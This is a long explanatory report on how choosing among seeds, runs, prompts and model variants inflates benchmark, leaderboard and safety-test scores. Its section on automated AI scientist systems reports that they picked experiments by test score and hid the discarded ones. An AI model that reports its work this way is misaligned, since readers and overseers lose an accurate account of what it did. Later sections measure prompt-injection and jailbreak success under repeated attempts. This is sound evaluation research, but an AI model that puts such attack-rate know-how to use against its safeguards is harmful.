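Roth made the broadest measurement, using classical algorithms instead of language models. One experiment covered 1,965 datasets, each a table of cases with a yes-or-no outcome to predict, and compared the best AUC among k seeds with the average. One algorithm was a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown with random choices, so the seed affects the result. The other was logistic regression, which has a single best solution that training finds whatever the seed.

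| Seeds tried | Gain in AUC, random forest | Best-of-k formula with σ = 0.0105 | Gain in AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.000 |

Roth describes the growth as logarithmic and fits the curve 0.0055 + 0.0046 ln k. That curve can't be right for small k, because it predicts a gain of 0.0055 from a single seed, when there is nothing to choose between. The best-of-k formula gives zero gain for a single seed and matches all five measurements to three decimal places with one adjustable number. It also predicts slower growth beyond 100 seeds than Roth's curve does.

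Roth found that some well-known mistakes change scores less than the 0.016 gained from ten seeds. Textbooks warn against scaling the data before setting aside the test cases, because information about the test cases then leaks into training. On these datasets, that mistake changed the average AUC by less than 0.001.

In a separate experiment, Roth found a much larger gain from picking the best of ten seeds, +0.045, with gains on 92% of datasets. Roth uses both figures without reconciling them. Averaging the two algorithms can't explain the gap, because the zero for logistic regression would bring the average below 0.016. Something else must have varied more in the experiment with the larger gain, possibly the division of each dataset into training and test cases, which programs often control with the same seed. Roth's description isn't detailed enough to confirm this. The lower figure is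 the safer estimate for a seed that affects only training.

The effect of dataset size is also less clear than Roth's summary suggests. To measure it, Roth cut large datasets down to various sizes and compared the gain from using test scores to choose among ten seeds with the gain from using them to choose among configurations (algorithms with particular settings).

| Rows used | Datasets | Gain from choosing among seeds | Gain from choosing among configurations |
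|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 239 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 500 | 239 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 239 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 152 | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 94 | 0.003 | 0.035 |

Roth concludes that the gain from seeds shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, and effectively vanishes by 5,000 rows. The numbers don't follow that rule. Under it, the gain would halve between 500 and 2,000 rows, then fall by about a third between 2,000 and 5,000. Instead it hardly changed over the first range and fell by nearly nine-tenths over the second. That drop coincides with the removal of 87 of the smaller datasets from the comparison.

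The loss of the 87 datasets doesn't explain this well either. If the other 152 had followed the 1/√n rule, the 87 would have needed an average gain of about 0.14 at 2,000 rows, which is as large as the whole group's average gain at 50 rows. The two stages of the experiment probably differed in some other way too. It is reasonable to expect less noise from more data, but these results don't establish that 5,000 rows is a safe size.

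Roth compared choosing among seeds with choosing among configurations to separate luck from real differences, and this contrast is more robust. With up to 2,000 rows, the datasets that gained the most from choosing among seeds also gained the most from choosing among configurations, with a correlation above 0.96. At 10,000 rows the correlation was about zero, as expected if noise drives both gains only on small datasets.

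None of these sizes carries over to language models. Roth tested no neural networks, and the seeds in these experiments don't control how a model samples its answers. Even the smallest dataset in the collection has 100 rows, more than three times the number of questions in AIME'24. A change of 0.016 in AUC is also not the same as 1.6 points of accuracy.

### When seeds hardly matter

On some evaluations, choosing the best seed barely raises the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepSeek's small model averaged 84.9% over three runs of MATH500, which has 500 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but most of the other models they tested also varied by less than two points.

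Two evaluations from 2026 reduce the noise in different ways. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) still uses AIME'24 but averages 32 answers to each question, so every score rests on 960 answers. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses many more questions. It tests whether models revise a conclusion when new facts arrive, with 18,390 questions across 900 computer-generated conversations.

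A short formula covers both designs. If a test has n questions and the model gives m independent answers to each, the standard deviation of the score is

√(τ² + v/(nm)).

Here v is the average variance of a single answer, and τ is the standard deviation between training runs. If the developer chooses only among runs of one finished model, τ is zero. More questions or more answers shrink the second term but not τ, which falls only if the developer averages several training runs.

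The first four rows of the table assume that v is 1/12, as in the earlier example of a 30-question benchmark. The last row uses the variation the Greek researchers measured.

| What each score rests on | Standard deviation | Gain from reporting the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one answer each | 5.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 500 questions, one answer each | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 30 questions, 32 answers each | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
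| 18,390 questions, one answer each | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 questions, a new training run each time | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |

The figure for 18,390 questions understates the gain, because questions in the same conversation build on one another. If the answers in each conversation were all right or all wrong together, the benchmark would amount to about 900 independent draws, and reporting the best of ten would add 1.5 points. Sadhu and colleagues also generated 1,200 more conversations from 20 seeds to check that their results were stable. Those seeds change the questions, so differences between them reflect more than luck in answering.

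A point or two of luck matters more when the claimed improvement is small. A new training method from Gkountouras and colleagues raised a model's average from 66.0% to 76.5% on a set of 83 competition problems, far more than luck in sampling answers could produce. On AIME'25 it raised the average from 30.1% to 32.6%. That gain is only about twice the standard error of the difference, so luck could account for a good part of it.

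At a temperature of zero, the answering seed has no effect because the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text. The training seed can still make a large difference, as the Greek experiment showed.

### What readers can find out

To correct a score for selection, a reader needs to know how many runs the developer made and how much their scores varied. A reader would naturally look for this in the model card, a document published with a model that describes its training and performance. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They took the 100 most downloaded and drew another 200 at random from the rest of the top 5,000. Two models in each group had no card.

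| The card | Random sample (198 cards) | Most downloaded (98 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives evaluation scores | 144 | 48 |
| Lists a fixed training seed | 110 | 22 |
| Gives results from more than one training run | 3 | 0 |
| Discloses a choice among seeds | 1 | 1 |
| Discloses a choice among configurations | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the failure rate of training runs | 0 | 0 |

Readers can't learn from a listed seed how many others the developer tried. The two cards that disclose a choice among seeds both describe the released model as the best of three. If scores across seeds follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Readers of these cards can therefore expect some inflation, but they need the standard deviation to estimate it and subtract it from the score.

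Choi and colleagues propose an addition to the model card, which they call a recipe card. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the lowest acceptable score, the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of runs.
2. The developer trains the model that many times with fresh seeds and discards nothing.
3. The card gives every score, the number of failures and an upper limit on the true failure rate.

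The number of runs limits which claims the card can support. If 10% of runs fail, the chance of 22 successes in a row is just under 10%, so 22 runs without a failure are enough to claim with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail. At the same confidence, the limit is 3.8% after 59 runs without a failure and 37% after five.

An average score doesn't show how often individual runs fall below a required score. One set of 2,124 training runs covered 36 combinations of model and amount of training data. The average was above the required 70% in 27 combinations, but in 15 of those, more than one run in ten scored below 70%.

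The extra training was quick for the models tested. Fifty-nine runs took under seven minutes for the smallest and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion parameters. Extra training would be a serious expense for much larger models, but developers could at least list the runs they have already made, which requires no new training.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, under the proposal, no outsider can confirm that the developer counted every run. Someone with the same data could repeat the training and expose a very wrong failure rate, but a few missing runs would go unnoticed. Developers also have little reason to report their failures, so they would probably adopt the proposal only under pressure from buyers, regulators or the websites that host models.

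### Evidence that anyone chose on purpose

The experiments show that choosing a seed can inflate a score, but not that developers search for lucky seeds and hide the other results. Zhu and colleagues, whose subtitle includes the phrase "strategic overclaiming", argue that favourable test conditions explain part of the gains that many developers report. Their evidence is that scores are sensitive to those conditions, and they have no records of runs that a developer made and suppressed.

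Hochlehnert and colleagues list how developers originally evaluated 21 reasoning models on AIME'24, and give the number of runs for 20 of them. Seventeen of those 20 scores were averages of at least four runs. The other three came from single runs at a temperature of zero, where the answering seed shouldn't matter. The Open-RS developers averaged 32 runs, which leaves a standard error of little more than a point, so luck in sampling answers is a poor explanation for their missing gains of 10 to 15 points. Differences in test settings or in the choice of model version are more likely explanations.

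In the survey's random sample of model cards, 110 list a training seed, and 92 of those list 42, the default value in the software that half of the sampled developers used to write their cards. If developers had each tried ten seeds and released the best model, the winning seed would have been 42 only about a tenth of the time, so most of these developers probably never searched through seeds. They could still have chosen among other settings while leaving the seed at 42, and the cards that list no seed provide no such evidence.

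A single high score is weak evidence that a developer reported the best of several runs, because about 6% of honest single runs score at least as high as the average best of ten. Stronger evidence would be a pattern across many publications in which independent repeats usually score lower than the published results. If developers reported typical runs, repeats would score higher about as often as lower.

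Even a consistent excess could arise without dishonesty. If 20 teams each test a worthless method once, and only those with encouraging scores publish, each published score comes from a single, honestly reported run, but the scores are inflated as a group. The same can happen within one team. The Greek researchers trained 15 versions of one model, and the best scored 76.5%, slightly below the 77.2% of the model they had started from. If one version had happened to score 80%, they might have published it in good faith as an improvement, because they had not yet measured how much the seed alone could change the score.

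## What changes when the choice is among prompts, checkpoints or model variants?

Checkpoints and model variants differ in quality as well as in how lucky their scores are, so trying many and keeping the best is a normal part of development. The score is misleading if developers report the same test result they used to choose the model, or test one version and release another. In 2025, both problems were the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models.

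### A ranking made from votes

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, and now Arena), a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

The published score is 1,000 + 400 log₁₀ θ. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. The scores have a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000.

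Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names. The site gives them the results privately and publishes a score only if they release the model. A company can therefore test several variants, release the one that voters like best, and leave no public record of the others' scores.

### Private tests before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private tests. Some of the researchers worked with Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they sampled contests on the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate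 because models can be wrong about their origins. For example, some entries that identified themselves as ChatGPT belonged to LMArena.

The scores of the 27 variants are private, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained from choosing among them. Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain with a simulation. They scattered the true scores of imaginary variants around 1,200, simulated the votes and recorded the best result. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above the average. Their summary of findings instead gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. By the best-of-k formula, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 27 points between variants and the second requires 65. We can't learn from the simulation which spread is realistic, because the researchers had to choose the spread themselves.

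Their appendix is more useful because it separates noise in the votes from real differences between variants. The table applies the best-of-k formula to the appendix's example of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| | Identical variants | True scores with a standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | 14 points | 47 points |
| Real lead | 0 | 43 points |
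| Luck | 14 points | 4 points |

(The appendix gives apparent leads of 18 and 56 points, mainly because it uses an approximation for cₖ that is too high for 50 draws.)

Singh and colleagues describe the whole lead as selection bias and warn that, when the variants differ, it persists however many votes the site collects, but the part that persists reflects a real difference between the variants. In the second case, the model would keep 43 of the 47 points in a fresh set of votes, because the company would have found a model that voters prefer. A rival that entered only one variant could still fairly complain that it had fewer chances to find such a model.

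In a small live experiment, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,069 and 1,052 under different names, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference between the versions. Two pairs are too few to measure the usual gain, but the identical copies show that a company could climb several places by entering the same model twice and hiding the lower score.

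### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these criticisms.

- **The size of the gain.** LMArena points out that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expects this to shrink to zero as fresh votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so the operators are largely right about luck.
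- **Identical copies.** LMArena replies that the two scores lie within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a company that can hide its lower score benefits from exactly this kind of noise.
- **Favouritism.** LMArena says that any company may enter as many variants as the system has room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.
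- **An unstated policy.** The site published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. However, LMArena also promised to say explicitly in future that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the rules hadn't made this clear.
- **Training on Arena data.** The site shares conversations with the companies whose models it tests, so extra variants also bring extra data. Singh and colleagues found that training on such data raised a model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that they measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge. The published abstract of the paper now names ArenaHard when it gives the figure.
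- **Open models.** Singh and colleagues put the share of open-source models at 8.8%, while LMArena counts 40.9% as open. Most of the gap comes from models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose licences impose restrictions.

LMArena also argues that a large gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good for users. The operators had earlier said, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that it was good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But "better" here means more popular with the site's voters. In the experiment with Arena data, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

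### One model for the leaderboard and another for the public

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for a model called Maverick. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

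The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version". LMArena published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, in which it tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site adjusted for style, the model fell from second place to fifth. The version that the public could download came 32nd. Neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a gap of 30 places makes the difference sound larger than it was, but the two versions clearly did not perform alike.

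LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

More votes would not have solved this problem. The score of 1,417 may have been quite accurate for the experimental version, but it was weak evidence about the model users could download.

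Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table of results put together in this way can describe a model that doesn't exist, with one variant's score in mathematics and another's in conversation. Each score could be correct, yet no single model could achieve them all. (Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained its models on test questions.)

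### The leaderboard's rules in 2026

After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if it had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after the release.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, goes further than the earlier rules by making the score of any model that a company tested anonymously preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, regardless of how many variants there were. However, it no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

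They also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that previews a model on the site before its official release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Once Arena begins testing a released model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

A newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private selection. Companies can test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before voting on it is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of variants and for companies to publish the scores of those they drop, but the policy requires neither. Private tests are also common, with more than 300 reported in LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, alongside more than 400 public models.

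Fresh votes should remove most of what luck added to the winning variant's score, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried. The April version also let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The newer version omits the sentence that allowed this.

### How far the prompt can move a score

Many benchmarks show the model a few solved examples before each question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates those examples, and tried 30 options, including commas and hash signs. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. An evaluator could put any of the models in first place by choosing the character.

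However, the gap between best and worst exaggerates how much a developer can gain. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with its best character and 33.0% with its worst, but its average was 69.3%. Choosing the best character would raise its score 9 points above the average and choosing the worst would lower it by 36, so the choice of prompt is much more useful for making a rival's model look bad than for making one's own look good.

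Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They altered the wording or layout of questions without changing the correct answers, and ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop from the original score. The table gives the average drop in points for three of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
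|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing errors | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters at the start and end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The published ranges imply that even the best altered prompt beat the original by no more than about three points on average, and usually did not beat it at all. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. They call this an upper bound because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the prompt's effect from randomness in the answers.

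A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, but these may include many swaps between models that were almost tied. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses a more informative measure, the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, which is 1 when every prompt puts the models in the same order. If two neighbours in a ranking of eight models swap places, the ranking counts as changed, but the correlation between the old and new orders is still 0.98.

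*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with prompts that ranged from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score moved by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Prompt wording could therefore change the order of closely matched models, since a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model in the crowded middle several places, but the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones.

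Searching for a good prompt is legitimate if the developer publishes it, because users can then get the same benefit. A comparison between models becomes unfair when a developer tunes the prompt for its own model but tests rival models with the wording that came with the benchmark.

### Automated researchers that favour good results

Software can now make these choices without a person deciding to cheat. An *AI scientist system* uses language models to propose a hypothesis, run the experiments and write the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The task was invented for the study, so the systems couldn't have learnt the answers from the internet.

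Both systems have a built-in step that scores experiments and decides which ones to report. That step had access to the test results, although neither system used the test data to train its models. It consistently favoured experiments with high test scores, even when they did poorly on the training data or on the validation data, a separate set meant for making such choices. A reader would see one successful experiment and have no reason to suspect that the system had selected it by its test score.

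Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect this and three other kinds of methodological fault. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code. The results cover only two systems from 2025, but the remedy doesn't depend on how capable the system is, because no reader can find a discarded experiment in a paper that leaves it out.

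### Agents that reuse one benchmark

A self-improving agent repeats the selection many times. It proposes changes to its own code, prompts or training, tests them on a benchmark, keeps the best and starts again from there. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three reasons why such an agent accepts changes that don't help:

1. In each round, it picks the best of several candidates, which favours lucky ones.
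2. Over many rounds, it has many chances to make a mistake.
3. Each result influences the next proposals, so the agent gradually adapts to the particular questions in the benchmark.

Ordinary statistical corrections deal with the first two but not the third, because they assume nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

To measure the damage, Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that identifies forest types from map data. The model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and each run used the same 2,000 test examples throughout. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples not used in the search, and counted it as a false improvement if it brought no gain on those examples. The table covers 30 runs for each rule.

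| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted (approximate) | False | Final real gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate if it beats the current version | 390 | 75 (19%) | 7.0 points |
| Keep and modify a group of top scorers | 429 | 89 (21%) | 6.7 points |
| Require a significant result at the 5% level | 192 | 4 (2%) | 6.5 points |
| The same, with the 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 39 | 0 | 2.4 points |
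| REUSE, their proposed rule | 96 | 0 | 7.0 points |

More test data helped, but even with 10,000 examples the first rule accepted 71 false improvements, about 17% of the total.

REUSE tells the agent only which candidate won, if any, and never reveals the scores. This limits what the agent can learn about the test. With eight candidates, each round has only nine possible outcomes, so it is possible to count every history that the agent could have seen. REUSE then divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise in any of them. At round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates, each comparison receives

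α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where α is the allowed chance of any false improvement in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which the agent made progress.

The test uses only the examples on which the old and new versions differ. Suppose α is 5%, half of each allowance goes to this test, and the versions differ on 100 examples. In the first round, a candidate must win at least 67. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it must win at least 89. The rule is lenient early on, when large improvements are easiest to find, and becomes very strict later. This probably explains why it does so much better than dividing the allowance equally.

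The false improvements did little harm in this experiment. The simplest rule made 75 mistakes and still ended with as large a real gain as REUSE, presumably because most of the mistakes were small. The simplest rule's final score on the reused test overstated the improvement by only 0.4 points. The more serious problem was that about one in five of its reported improvements was false. The experiment covers one classification task with a weak proposer, and a stronger agent with access to detailed scores might adapt to the test much more effectively.

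### Fresh questions and a measured baseline

Sun and colleagues could recognise the false improvements only because they had set aside the 50,000 examples. The same method works for any choice among checkpoints, prompts or variants. The developer picks a winner with one set of questions, stops changing it, and then tests it once on questions that had no influence on the choice. On average, only the real part of the winner's lead remains, as in the earlier example of ten checkpoints.

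The second set has to be large enough to detect the lead. If two versions get different results on a fraction d of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(d/n). With disagreement on 20% of questions, that limit is 2 percentage points for a set of 500 and 1 point for a set of 2,000. A real lead of 2 points could easily go undetected on the smaller set. The developer also has to avoid changing the model after a disappointing result, because the second set would then become part of the selection.

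Measurements on fresh questions can still be noisy, so an unchanged model can appear to improve. In *Phantom Gains*, Cheng Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems without training it in between. They took the model's single most probable answer each time, yet it appeared to have learnt to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine. Most of these changes came from the way the server processed several requests together.

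They found a larger false gain with a popular measure of new abilities, which counts the problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. The untrained model failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts at each. In a second set of 128 attempts, still without training, it solved seven of them exactly once each. The measure would count these seven, 28% of the previously unsolved problems, as new abilities.

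The remedy is to run an untrained copy through the same tests as the trained models and measure its apparent gain. Across 110 such comparisons, chance produced apparent gains of 0% to 36% in the untrained model. Models trained on their own majority answers gained 17% to 36%, which is within that range and so is no evidence of new ability. Models trained on a stronger model's answers gained 55% to 67%, well above that range.

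## How does selective rerunning distort safety tests and red-team results?

Selective rerunning can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on who chooses which run to report. The method of counting repeated attempts can matter even more than the choice of run.

Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and a model gives a harmful answer to each of them 2% of the time. A tester runs the whole test ten times. Each of these summaries would be true:

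| Summary of the ten runs | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| The cleanest run | 1.1% |
| The average of all ten runs | 2.0% |
| The worst run | 3.0% |
| The share of prompts that failed at least once | 18.3% |

A developer who publishes only the cleanest run understates the failure rate by almost half, and a critic who publishes only the worst run overstates it by half. The failure rate over ten attempts per prompt is legitimate if the report discloses the number of attempts, but a reader who mistakes it for an ordinary failure rate will think the model fails nine times as often as it does.

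### One attempt or many

The *per-attempt rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. The *k-attempt rate* is the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each fails with probability p, the k-attempt rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same formula gives a beacon attacker's chance of getting at least one favorable outcome.

The per-attempt rate is the right one for estimating how many harmful answers a model will give in ordinary use. At a 2% rate, a million similar requests would produce about 20,000 harmful answers. The k-attempt rate is better for estimating the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, for example to make an AI agent send private files to a stranger. The per-attempt rate understates that risk. k should reflect how many attempts a real attacker could make before somebody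 noticed.

The formula usually overstates the k-attempt rate, because some prompts are much more likely to produce failures than others. In all three of these invented cases, the per-attempt rate is 2%:

| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| A tenth of the prompts fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
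| One prompt in 50 always fails, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Attempts on the same prompt therefore tend to succeed or fail together. They can also depend on each other because the model nearly repeats its answer at a temperature of zero, or because an attacker learns from earlier refusals. Learning can push the k-attempt rate above the formula's prediction.

Published results show the effect of uneven prompts. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

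*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that failure rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of prompts with no failure after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many prompts have failure rates near zero. For example, if 60% of prompts have no failure in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will have none in 1,000.

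Their best method used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. However, a beta distribution implies that the model will eventually fail on every prompt. If there are some prompts on which it would never fail, extrapolating far enough will overstate the risk.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attack methods can depend on the number of attempts, k. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had the higher success rate with a single attempt, but the other had the higher rate with 15.

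### Refusals that change with the seed

A model may refuse a request under one seed and answer it under another. In *The Instability of Safety* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026), Larsen (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

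| Model | Requests whose label changed at least once in 20 answers | The same, five seeds at temperature 0 | The same, five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These "flip rates" are k-attempt rates, since a single unusual answer in 20 counts as a flip. They would rise with more seeds. Many of the flips were between refusing and partly complying. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

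For someone who tests each prompt once, a more useful figure is how often a single answer differs from the majority. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was about 7.5% of requests when Larsen pooled all four temperatures, 1.3% at a temperature of zero, and 9.7% at a temperature of one. Larsen treats the majority answer as correct, but each single answer counts toward that majority, so the real error rate is probably somewhat higher.

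Errors on individual prompts partly cancel out in the overall score. If 9.7% of answers differ from the majority and each prompt has its own random draw, the standard deviation of a score on 876 prompts is at most about one point. Picking the best of ten seeds would then lower the failure rate by at most 1.6 points. Llama fully complied with only 5.9% of the requests, so a drop of 1.6 points would hide about a quarter of the failures.

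Some of the instability came from the judge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave each of 154 requests the same answer under all five seeds, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. A tester could therefore improve a safety score by rerunning only the judge.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing two rates fairly. The rates must measure quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

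They describe an earlier study that broke the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. But its own method generated 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the rival method generated one response per prompt. With 392 independent attempts, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The study's figures therefore can't show which method is better.

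Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a baseline that such comparisons often omit. They gave Llama 2 7B the original harmful requests with no attack method applied, counted a success if any of 50 responses complied, and found a success rate of 83%. A large comparison of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best one on the same model, also counting any success among about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but much of the best method's apparent power may have come from the number of attempts.

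The judge can break the second condition. If the true success rate is α, a judge that recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of harmless answers will report an average rate of

Tα + F(1 − α).

Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's unsafe answers and 16% of its safe ones, that model's reported rate of unsafe answers is 46%. If the judge flags 90% of the second model's unsafe answers and 30% of its safe ones, the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

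False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 0.1% of answers are real failures, a judge that flags 90% of failures and 1% of harmless answers will flag about 1.1% of all answers, eleven times the true failure rate. Repeated attempts add more false alarms. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm on 98% of perfectly safe prompts after 392 attempts at each.

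The choice of attacker can reverse a ranking too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety and capability report published with the model, gives results for two versions of an automated attacker. Each version made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on and without Anthropic's extra defences against prompt injection:

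| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger one. The table also shows why a report should give both per-attempt and per-scenario rates. If every attempt by the earlier attacker had had a 9.26% chance of success, all 40 scenarios would have had a success, but nine had none. The scenario counts for the stronger attacker are all close to the maximum, so they don't show the large difference between the per-attempt rates.

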